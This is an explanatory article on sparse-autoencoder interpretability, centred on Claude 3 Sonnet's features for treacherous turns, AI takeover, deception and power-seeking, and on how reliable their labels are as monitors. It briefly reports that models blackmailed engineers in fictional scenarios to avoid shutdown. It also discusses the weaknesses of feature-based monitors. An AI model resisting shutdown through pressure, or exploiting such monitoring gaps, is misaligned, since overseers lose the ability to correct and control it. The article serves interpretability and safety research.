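# Sparse autoencoder features for rogue, deceptive and power-seeking AI in language models

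## How concepts are found inside a language model and tested

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal activity, and a person can usually learn nothing from any single number. Since about 2023, researchers have partly got around this problem by training a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activity and tends to stand for one concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program, or sadness.

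In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found features for treacherous turns, takeover plots and machines that revolt against humanity. How much we can conclude from this list depends on how researchers find a feature, name it and check that the name fits.

### The residual stream and superposition

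A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from the vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, so the vector halfway through the model contains what the first half passes to the second. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

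The individual coordinates of this vector have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinates. Their working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present.

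A space with 5,000 dimensions holds only 5,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a model that can discuss chemistry, football and Icelandic politics presumably needs more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model also uses directions that are *almost* at right angles, because a high-dimensional space holds vastly more of them. These directions interfere with one another. If two have a cosine of 0.1, then 10 units of one look like 1 unit of the other. This interference is rare when most concepts are absent from most texts, so the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs it.

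Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to check. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored the others too, in overlapping directions, and used a simple nonlinearity to filter out the resulting noise. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far the result carries over to real models. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though it is a central motivation for SAEs.

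### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If a model's activity really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a huge stock, one can try to recover the stock from many samples of the activity. An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token, a vector of $D$ numbers. The index $i$ runs over the $F$ features, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The row $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ holds the learned weights that detect feature $i$, and $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive.

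The decoder then tries to rebuild the activity from these values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, one column of the decoder's table of weights, is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $\mathbf{c}$ is another learned offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

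$$\text{loss} = \Big\langle\, |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{w}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{w}_F|\big) \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean the average over samples of activity, and the upright bars give the Euclidean length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so training favors reconstructing each token's activity with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching the columns to compensate. Including the length also allows a feature's activation to be defined as $f_i$ times the length of its column, measured along a unit vector in the column's direction.

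An SAE learns a direction because it helps to reconstruct the model's activity with few features active at once. The training loss has no term for particular concepts, such as bridges or betrayal.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. The model could list all the London boroughs, but this SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The team estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working features before it had one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence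 that the model lacks the concept.

Later SAEs mostly keep this design but change how they enforce sparsity. *LangFIR* (2026) describes the two common variants. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K largest activations on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any activation below a learned threshold.

### How a feature gets its meaning

A newly trained SAE gives researchers millions of numbered but unlabeled features. To label a feature, they first collect its activating text, the passages in a large text collection on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues took theirs from two public research collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. They also sampled passages with weaker activation, since the strongest examples can make a feature seem to match a concept more closely than it does. Another language model then reads the passages and writes a short description, the label. The team compared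 these labels to helpful variable names in a program, and they deserve about as much trust, since a variable's name suggests what it holds but doesn't guarantee it.

One of two tests that can support a feature's label is specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations of each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, and weak ones scored much lower. The team had picked these four features because they were straightforward, so the scores are not representative of the average feature, let alone one for an abstract concept such as hidden intent.

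In the other test, researchers change the feature's value while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. A feature for errors in code illustrates both tests. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so "typo" would have been the wrong label. When researchers set the feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output of the repaired version.

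Neither test covers sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures how often a feature that fires on a passage still fires after someone rewords the passage without changing its meaning. In Top-K SAEs on GPT-2, a small and old model, this rate fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features as the SAEs grew in the usual way, while common features stayed highly stable. Features for AI treachery are probably rare, so if the result holds in larger models, a monitor can infer much less from such a feature not firing than from it firing.

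### Searching among millions

Researchers search for features with prompts because 34 million features are too many to read through. In the simplest search, they give the model one sentence about the concept and list the features that activate most strongly. Much of that list is usually irrelevant, such as features for punctuation or particular words. Templeton and colleagues got better results from sets of prompts. They wrote, or had a Claude model write, varied prompts on one theme, such as AIs pretending to be good, and kept only the features that were active on all of them. They then discarded any feature that also fired on negative prompts, which were similar in form but lacked the concept, so the remaining features should track the theme rather than the phrasing.

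The method works and requires few resources, but a search for features of deceptive AI among millions of candidates will very likely find something. Finding such a feature is little evidence of how often it is active in ordinary use.

Researchers can also search near a feature they have already found, because features whose directions lie close together tend to have related meanings. Later teams also compare feature activations in two versions of a model, a technique called model diffing. Another method ranks features by attribution, an estimate of how much the next token would change if the feature were off. This ranking can look very different from a ranking by activity, because a feature can be highly active on a passage and contribute almost nothing to what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball.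 Getting to Sacramento requires identifying the state as California, and turning the California feature off did affect the answer, yet it was only the 97th most active feature on the prompt. Of the ten most active features, three were among the ten with the largest effect. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

### Steering, step by step

Steering means changing the activity along a feature's direction during a run. The version that Templeton and colleagues used, clamping, fixes the feature at a chosen value:

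1. Take the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ at the SAE's layer and split it into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, which is whatever the reconstruction missed.
2. In the reconstruction, replace the value of one feature with the chosen value and leave all the others as they were.
3. Add the error back, unchanged.
4. Run the remaining layers on the result. Do the same at every token position.

Keeping the error matters. Without it, the later layers would receive a degraded copy of the activity, and any odd behaviour might come from the missing third of the variance. With it, everything cancels except the one change. If the feature's activation was $a$, the clamped value is $v$, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction with length one, the new activity is

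$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Researchers state $v$ as a multiple of the highest activation they have observed for that feature. Suppose the maximum is 8 and the feature is now at 0. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum sets $v = 40$, so the procedure adds 40 units along $\mathbf{d}$. If the feature were already at 3, the procedure would add 37. Clamping the feature from 0 to −2 times its maximum sets $v = -16$, a value the encoder can never output, and subtracts 16 units along $\mathbf{d}$.

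Forty units is a large change to the model's activity. Templeton and colleagues scaled that activity so that its average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Anthropic has not published that number for Claude 3 Sonnet, but if it were 4,096, the typical length would be about 64. The team usually had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results, probably because related features normally fire together and steering changes only one of them. Most of its experiments stayed between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times, the model tends to repeat a single token endlessly. Steering therefore puts the model in a state that ordinary text would seldom or never produce, and its behaviour there shows what a direction *can* cause.

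Steering a feature can also have an effect that doesn't match its label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" ("as an AI, I do not…") based on the text that activated it. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong positive steering reduced that rate to zero. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, steering against the direction of a similar feature produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we".

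If inhibiting a single feature, or pushing against its direction, changes nothing, the feature may still matter, because other features may have compensated for it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen inhibited three related Qwen features one at a time, and the model still wrote usable recipes. When they inhibited all three together, the model wrote placeholder text instead of recipes and instructions for changing a tyre.

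SAE steering can still be useful. Enthusiasm for it declined after an earlier benchmark found that simple baselines beat it, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes much of that poor performance to the feature labels. SAE steering matched the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a light form of fine-tuning, when the labels were chosen by a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features.

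### Why features for dangerous AI attract interest

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about hostile machines, including novels, film plots, news stories and technical literature that warns about scheming AI. A developer then trains the model to play an AI assistant. The worry is that the model will draw on those stories to fill in the role and act as their machines do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names the Terminator and HAL 9000 as such bad role models. It also describes a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, a stock example from tales of AI takeover that its training is unlikely to have rewarded. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), models from across the industry have also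 blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. If a model does take on a villain's role, features that represent that role are a natural place to look for evidence of it.

The hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a controlled experiment, training models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in its treatment of AI. The baseline model chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios. The rate was 51% with added documents about misaligned AIs, 31% with AI text filtered out, and 9% with added documents about well-behaved AIs. The differences shrank but persisted after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs now scored better than the baseline. The evidence that good examples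 help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Even before post-training, the rise from 45% to 51% disappeared on questions that had no matching documents in the training text.

### Representing a concept, applying it to oneself, acting on it

Templeton and colleagues warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Every feature in the cases below needs a similar distinction.

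A model *represents* betrayal if some direction in its activations responds to betrayal in a text. Showing that such text activates the direction is enough to establish this. Any model that can summarise a spy novel needs a representation like this, so finding one should not cause alarm.

A model *applies* the concept to itself if the feature is part of how it represents its own role, and not just how it handles the topic at hand. Evidence for this has to come from text in which the model is the subject, and even that evidence is hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for harmful AI might fire because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless.

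A model *acts* on the concept of betrayal if it betrays someone itself. The behaviour is the main evidence of this, but researchers must still test whether the feature helped cause it. Producing bad behaviour by forcing a feature up is only weak evidence that it did. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude produced racist screeds, but they noted that this did not mean it would do so in normal operation. A stronger test is to find a model misbehaving unprompted, inhibit the feature, and see whether the misbehaviour stops.

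Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly reuses features from pretraining, so the assistant's traits are built from the same features as those of characters in novels. If they are right, the feature that fires on a traitor in a story would also fire on the assistant's own treachery. Its activation alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers also have to check which tokens it fired on and what the model wrote next.

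## Claude 3 Sonnet: the dangerous-AI features and the texts that activate them

Templeton and colleagues published their study in May 2024, eleven weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet. They examined the same post-trained version that customers were using. An appendix lists features that might matter for safety, with labels such as "Villainous plots to take over the world" and "Malicious self-aware AI posing a threat to humans". Most of the activating text that the paper prints is less alarming than the labels, and some of it is about getting along with one's boss.

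The team's three SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 2% of the features in the smallest were dead, meaning they never fired in a large sample of text, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about eleven times as many working ones. Fewer than 300 of its roughly 12 million working features were active at once, so the average one fired on less than one token in 40,000.

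### The catalogue

Eight members of the team searched for safety-relevant features. The appendix lists 90, of which 22 come from the smallest SAE and 68 from the largest. Claude wrote most of the labels and people wrote the others. The team sorted the features into eleven groups, most of which have little to do with AI and cover topics such as bias, slurs, software exploits, bombs, biological weapons and party politics.

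One group, "Dangers of artificial intelligence", has eleven features, all from the largest SAE. The table gives their shortened labels and the kind of writing each label suggests.

| Feature | Likely kind of writing |
|---|---|
| An AI becomes sentient and revolts against humanity | Science fiction |
| Malicious, self-aware AI threatens humans | Science fiction |
| Intelligent machines cause harm or escape control | Fiction or argument |
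| Advanced AI causes unintended harm and threatens human existence | Argument about AI risk |
| An AI pursues an instrumental goal with disregard for human values | Argument about AI risk |
| Optimization, agency, goals and coherence in AI systems | Technical argument |
| AI that recursively improves itself | Forum argument and film dialogue |
| AI must not harm humans | Argument, or fiction about laws for robots |
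| Prominent figures warn about advanced AI | News |
| AI models invent their own language | News |
| The game *Universal Paperclips* | Writing about games |

The right-hand column is inferred from the labels, except for the self-improvement feature, the only one of the eleven whose activating text appears in the paper.

An instrumental goal, such as gaining money or avoiding being switched off, is a step towards another goal. *Universal Paperclips* is a 2017 browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips and ends up converting the universe into them. The label for the *Universal Paperclips* feature mentions paperclips and progress through the game, so the feature may reflect how people talk about the game more than how they talk about AI risk. The feature for AIs that invent their own language probably reflects a story that spread in the press in 2017, after Facebook researchers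 let two chatbots negotiate with each other.

If the labels are right, Claude 3 Sonnet has separate features for two kinds of dangerous AI. The first two rows of the table describe an AI that is conscious and hates people, as in films. The fifth row describes an AI that is dangerous because people are in the way of its goal, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. Researchers on AI risk usually worry about this second kind, and a model that had learned about dangerous AI only from films would be unlikely to have a feature for it.

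There are eleven features, several with nearly the same label, but their number is a poor measure of how important AI takeover is in the model, because the number of features on a topic depends heavily on the size of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

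Two other groups concern scheming in general. The power-seeking group includes features for villainous plots to take over the world, traps and surprise attacks, political revolution, betrayal by friends, the desire to seize power, and world domination. It also includes a feature for drug harm, credit card theft and abuse, which fits the heading poorly. The group for deception and social manipulation has ten features, including ones for people who fool others, institutions that mislead the public, getting close to someone for an ulterior motive, biding time until the right moment, and seeming benign but being dangerous underneath. None of the 17 labels in these two groups mentions AI.

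Another group, "Situational awareness", has five features. They are for realizing that a situation is different from what one had thought, spying on someone, learning things by covert observation, suddenly feeling uneasy, and catching a hidden meaning. In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means that a model knows what it is and what situation it is in, for example that it is an AI undergoing a test. All five features would be useful for understanding the plot of a thriller, but nothing in their labels suggests this kind of self-knowledge.

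### Activating text for human scheming

The paper prints five of the twenty passages that most strongly activate each feature it discusses at length. The most interesting set is for the feature labeled "Treacherous turns" in the main text. In writing on AI risk, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

None of the five passages mentions an AI. One describes a company takeover as a bait and switch, in which the buyer owns everything once the deal closes. In another, a firm promises to make the world a better place, then brings in advertising once it dominates its market. A third warns that a prosecutor can go back on a promise as soon as the accused admits the charges. Another is a line of dialogue whose speaker suspects that a woman would "skip on me as soon as things went her way".

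The passages have almost no subject matter in common, but in each one, a party behaves well until it gets what it needs from the other, then changes its behaviour. The AI story follows the same pattern, so the label is defensible. It is impressive that a single direction in the model's activity responds to this pattern in corporate law, criminal law and romance.

The feature may represent "once they have what they want" rather than treachery. Each of the five passages has a word or phrase such as "once", "after", "now that" or "as soon as" at the point where things change, so the two kinds of feature would look much the same on this evidence. Telling them apart would require sentences with the same grammar but no betrayal, such as one about a company that lowers its prices once it has paid off its debts.

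The feature labelled "Biding time / hiding strength" activates on revenge drama. In one passage, a man stays silent for nearly ten years. In another, someone says that they must accept a humiliation because the army is too weak to take something back. In a third, a character has waited years for "the perfect moment for revenge". Three of the five passages contain "bide" or "biding", so the feature may respond partly to the phrase itself, but it also activates on the other two, so the phrase isn't required. The people in these passages mostly wait because they are weak, and none of the passages really shows anyone hiding strength.

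The label "Influence / manipulation" is much darker than the text that activates the feature. The passages include advice on how to stay "on your boss's radar" while working from home, the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach, and a suggestion to win back a Bureau Chief by throwing another house party. Only a passage about someone who has grown adept at getting into people's heads sounds sinister. The passages for "Secrecy or discreetness" are similarly mixed. They mention black-ops teams and blood that must flow "only in the shadows", but also a man who could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym.

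If a developer used such features as an alarm and monitored Claude 3 Sonnet for "treacherous turns", the alarm might go off whenever a user complained about a website that had filled up with adverts. Someone would then have to read the conversation to check whether the model itself was betraying anyone.

Templeton and colleagues see an advantage in this breadth. They noticed that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a thing and to actual instances of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities fires on essays about insecure code, on insecure code itself, and on pictures of people getting round security measures. They hoped that an SAE trained on enough discussion of a danger would also detect the danger when it occurred. If this held for treachery, a feature learned from film scripts and complaints about software companies would fire when a model double-crossed its user.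 But their evidence came from code, where it is easy to produce an actual instance and check.

### Activating text about AI: film dialogue, forum threads and news

The passages for "Self-improving AI" are all about machines, unlike the passages about human scheming. Most of them read like online arguments about the singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control. One writer imagines chains of AIs, each building a better one. Another says that an AI able to program itself would take us into "the realm of recursive" improvement. A third objects that infant brains learn without programming anything, and a fourth says that something will not suddenly disappear when machines can improve themselves. Another passage is a line of spoken dialogue about the day when technology can "improve and reproduce itself without our help".

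Texts by believers and doubters both activate this feature strongly, so it seems to represent the idea of self-improving AI whether or not the writer accepts it. The same is probably true of many features in the AI group, since people who argue about whether machines will revolt use the same concepts whichever side they are on. The group even includes a feature for the principle that AI must not harm humans. When one of these features activates, it is therefore reasonable to conclude that the text mentions dangerous AI, but the text could be a threat, a film review or a safety policy.

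The format of the passages suggests that some come from subtitles and others from online forums. Many consist of short quoted utterances one after another, like subtitles converted to plain text. Others have user names and rows of dashes between comments. In one passage, listed under a feature for sarcastic praise, the writer says that the reader's talent is wasted "here at hn", meaning Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The Pile, one of the two collections from which the team drew its examples, contains a large set of film and television subtitles and a set of Hacker News threads. The team left out books3, a collection of books in The Pile, so novels are probably rarer in the examples than in the model's training data.

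The balance between drama and forum argument in these examples depends on what was in the collection, so it does not show that Claude 3 Sonnet learned about treachery mainly from television. None of the printed passages for the scheming and self-improvement features is clearly a news report. The only evidence for news is two labels in the table above, and the features with those labels could instead be firing on forum threads, where a news story usually appears as a headline and link with comments underneath.

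### One feature under several labels

The same feature sometimes has different labels in the main text and the appendix. The labels differ most for the treacherous-turn feature. It is introduced in the running text as a feature for "coups and treacherous turns", labeled "Treacherous turns" above the examples, and listed in the appendix's deception group as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event".

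The appendix label fits the five printed passages best because it mentions people and a triggering event. The passages are about people and companies, and each has a triggering event. "Coups" matches nothing in them. "Treacherous turn" is not wrong, but it is a term from the literature on AI risk, so readers who know that literature will assume the feature has something to do with AI. Part of what makes the feature seem alarming is therefore the choice of label.

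The description of a biological-weapons feature also changes between the main text and the appendix. In its main text, *Scaling Monosemanticity* relates the feature to the *production* of such weapons and remarks that it could clearly play a role in harmful behaviour. The appendix labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons", which better fits the printed text. That text reads like a public-health briefing, warning that terrorists might use biological agents because they are hard to detect and that many disease-causing agents could serve as weapons.

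The feature groups can also be misleading. One feature fires when people discover that they have something in common, as when a character notices someone's braces and says "I have braces, too". The main text relates it to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, but the appendix lists it under deception and social manipulation, next to features for lying. A con artist could use this technique, but nearly everyone also uses it when making friends.

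### How much the examples can support

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, and the text from which they took examples contained none either. They pointed out that the examples might therefore misrepresent any feature concerned mainly with such conversations. The gap in the training text may be more serious. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from outside the company, reported training an SAE on chess data alone and finding only chess features. An SAE trained without any conversations between a user and an assistant had little opportunity to learn a feature for an assistant misleading a user. If Claude 3 Sonnet has such a feature, this catalogue probably doesn't include it, and the features for human schemers may be the nearest substitute. However, the SAEs worked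 well on images, which were even further from their training text.

The critique mainly objects to naming features after their strongest examples, which it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". According to grades the team itself collected, the bridge is irrelevant to the median passage where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active. The critique estimates by eye from the team's graph that under 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough to deserve the label.

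Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that features become less specific as they fire more weakly, and suggested several possible reasons. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the concepts badly, directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. Some weak activations are hard to connect to the label. For example, their feature for transport infrastructure fires strongly on tunnels and railway bridges, but also fires weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts. They argued, however, that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does.

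That defence is fair if the aim is to understand the model, but it is less helpful for building a monitor. A monitor with a low threshold for "malicious self-aware AI" will flag a great deal of irrelevant text, while one with a high threshold will miss cases in which the concept is present but faint. The Golden Gate Bridge is also an easy case, because a grader can check whether a passage mentions it. Judging whether a passage contains hidden intent is much harder, and the paper gives no comparable grades for the scheming features.

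The team also chose the list by hand, which limits what one can infer from missing features. The critique compared the 22 features listed from the smallest SAE with those listed from the largest. Only seven had a related feature in the larger SAE's list, and betrayal was among the 15 that did not. The critique concluded that SAEs do not consistently find the same features, so even a feature that "would completely solve AI alignment" might or might not appear, depending on the training run.

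This would be a serious problem if the list were complete, but a commenter replied that it probably wasn't, and bet at 80% confidence that the larger SAE had matches for at least some of the missing features. The list was in fact incomplete. It covered only the paper's appendix, which omits the influence and secrecy features that the main text discusses at length. The appendix also omits a feature from the smallest SAE that represents AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, which Templeton and colleagues report among those active when the model is asked about itself. This feature has an obvious counterpart in the larger SAE, "Malicious self-aware AI posing a threat to humans", so at least one dangerous-AI concept missed by the tally did recur. Templeton and colleagues did worry that a different SAE might group concepts of AI and dishonesty differently and so change some results,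 but they had not seen evidence of this.

### Whether the existence of these features is evidence of danger

Templeton and colleagues thought the features should surprise nobody, because the model was trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots, and predicting such text requires some representation of what happens in it. They added that the mere existence of the features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, which is harder to support than the first claim. They also warned that the work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety.

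Data in "Scaling Monosemanticity" support the claim that training text explains the features. The team counted how often certain chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data, and checked which of them had a feature. An SAE had an even chance of having a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of working features. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the rule extends to more abstract concepts, which the team did not test, then any AI story that people retell often enough, such as the game about paperclips, will get a feature.

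Text about AI is common. Tice and colleagues built a word filter to remove discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds from a large web collection, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The true share must be lower, because a word filter catches plenty of harmless material, but these concepts are not rare. Marks and colleagues also cite several studies in which SAEs trained on a model before post-training still worked well on it afterwards, as one would expect if post-training mostly reuses features from pretraining.

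The second claim, that existence should not change an estimate of danger, follows from a simple piece of probability. Let $F$ be the discovery that a model has a feature for AI revolt. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous}\mid F)}{P(\text{safe}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid \text{dangerous})}{P(F\mid \text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before the discovery, that the model is dangerous rather than safe. The fraction before it is the factor by which the discovery should change those odds. If nearly every capable model trained on the web has such a feature, whether it is safe or dangerous, this factor is close to one. For example, if 99% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones have the feature, finding it raises the odds of danger by only about 1%.

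Tice and colleagues found, however, that the text itself affects behaviour. On test questions for which they had written no matching training documents, their baseline model chose the misaligned option 40% of the time, and a model trained on the filtered text did so 22% of the time. If stories and arguments about AI both produce the features and make a model somewhat more likely to misbehave, then the features are a sign of something that matters for behaviour. In its 2026 post on the persona selection model, Anthropic suggested adding better AI role models to the training data, which implies that it thinks the bad ones have an effect.

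The features add little to what was already known, which is that Claude 3 Sonnet's training data included a lot of science fiction. Nearly all the models people use were trained on ordinary web text and presumably have similar features, so finding them in one model is not evidence that it is more dangerous than the others. The features could help distinguish these models from one trained on filtered text, which would presumably lack some of them and might also behave better. But the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as text about killer robots, so the lower rate of bad behavior can't be attributed entirely to removing the text about killer robots.

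Another, less reassuring reason to agree with Templeton and colleagues is that their method could find only features for things people write about. A feature for something specific to a dangerous model, such as its own plan to mislead its developers, would be real evidence of danger, but an SAE trained on subtitles, forum threads and other web text is poorly suited to finding it. The catalogue would probably look much the same for a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one, so it is equally weak evidence of danger and of safety.

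When Anthropic announced the study, it wrote that having a feature for sycophantic praise does not mean that Claude *will* be sycophantic, "but merely that it could be". The feature's presence alone does not establish even that. The team showed that Claude was capable of flattery by artificially increasing the feature's activation and observing that Claude then flattered a user. For most of the eleven features about dangerous AI, the paper gives a label and examples of text but no such experiment, so a feature that responds to stories of robot revolt shows only that the model can recognize them.

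Templeton and colleagues said that the more interesting question was when these features activate, and they listed several cases to study. The first was the tokens that stand for Claude's own identity. They said a study might find, for example, that Claude's sense of itself draws on many fictional AIs, with "trace amounts of identification with violent ones". The list also included jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

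## Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama asked about themselves

Templeton and colleagues ran a small preliminary test of which features fire on text about Claude's own identity. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They looked for the features that fired most strongly, discarded any that also fired when they asked about today's weather, and published twelve of the rest. One of the twelve is the feature for self-aware AI that escapes human control.

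All twelve come from the smallest of the three SAEs. In shortened form, their labels are:

- "I'm fine" and other positive but insincere answers
- ghosts, souls, angels and similar beings
- robots or AIs referred to as "she" or "he"
- androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings
- AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- being trapped or confined, for instance in a bottle
- statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency
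- first-person words such as "I" and "me"
- quotation marks and reported speech
- negation and non-existence
- employees doing a service job
- fictional characters who find out that they are fictional

Templeton and colleagues took the list to suggest that Claude's representation of its assistant role draws on common clichés about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. Part of the list seems to fit that reading, but three of the features are about grammar or punctuation, and two others would apply just as well to a human shop assistant who is tired but tells customers they're fine.

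### What the weather question removes

The weather question had the same chat format as the other four, so comparing against it removed features for the format itself and for an assistant about to reply. Those features are the most ordinary part of how the model represents its own role. The twelve features therefore reflect what is distinctive about the other four questions rather than how Claude represents itself overall.

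A question about the weather also differs from "How do you feel?" because it doesn't address anyone as "you" and has nothing to do with minds or feelings. A feature could therefore pass the filter by responding to questions about anyone's mind, not just the model's. Asking what it is like to be a nurse, or another company's chatbot, would have been a more informative control. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, made a similar comparison with OLMo 2, a small open model, by asking what it is like to be "you" and what it is like to be a toaster. The model denied having any experience in 19 of 25 answers about itself and in 8 of 25 about the toaster. Šekrst measured only what the model wrote, but the same pair of questions could also be used to test features.

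Templeton and colleagues also did not publish how strongly each of the twelve features fired. This matters because a feature's weak activations often have little to do with its label. Their description doesn't make clear whether a feature had to fire on all four questions. If not, "How are you doing?" could have produced the "I'm fine" feature by itself.

They did not run the same questions on the pretrained model, although they mention that their method works there too. If the pretrained model had produced the same list, it would likely have come from how web text treats questions put to machines. If only the post-trained model had produced it, Anthropic's training would be a possible cause. They also did not steer any of the twelve features to see whether Claude's answers changed, so it is unknown whether the threat feature affected what Claude wrote next.

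Another deflationary explanation is the SAE's small size. Small SAEs tend to have broader features, so this one may have had no separate feature for a harmless AI that talks about its inner life. The feature for menacing self-aware AI would then be the closest match, and it would fire on any self-aware machine, including a friendly one.

### The harmless reading and the violent one

Templeton and colleagues offered a benign explanation, that Claude might use features for emotion to say it has no emotions, just as it might use a feature for harmful AI to say it is harmless.

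The first half of this fits the list well. Features for robots, negation and machines that lack consciousness are what a model would need to write the usual disclaimer, and the prompts stop where Claude's answer would begin. The second half is less convincing, because none of the four questions is about safety, and asking how someone is doing rarely calls for an answer about being harmless.

A plainer explanation is that the models associate such questions with fiction. When someone in a text asks a machine how it feels, the text is often a story, and machines in stories often turn out to be dangerous. Šekrst's study gives this some support. The pretrained version of OLMo 2 produced 765 passages in which an AI described itself in the first person, and 74% came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Those prompts invite such passages, so the share is better evidence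 of where the model will write them than of how common they are in its training text.

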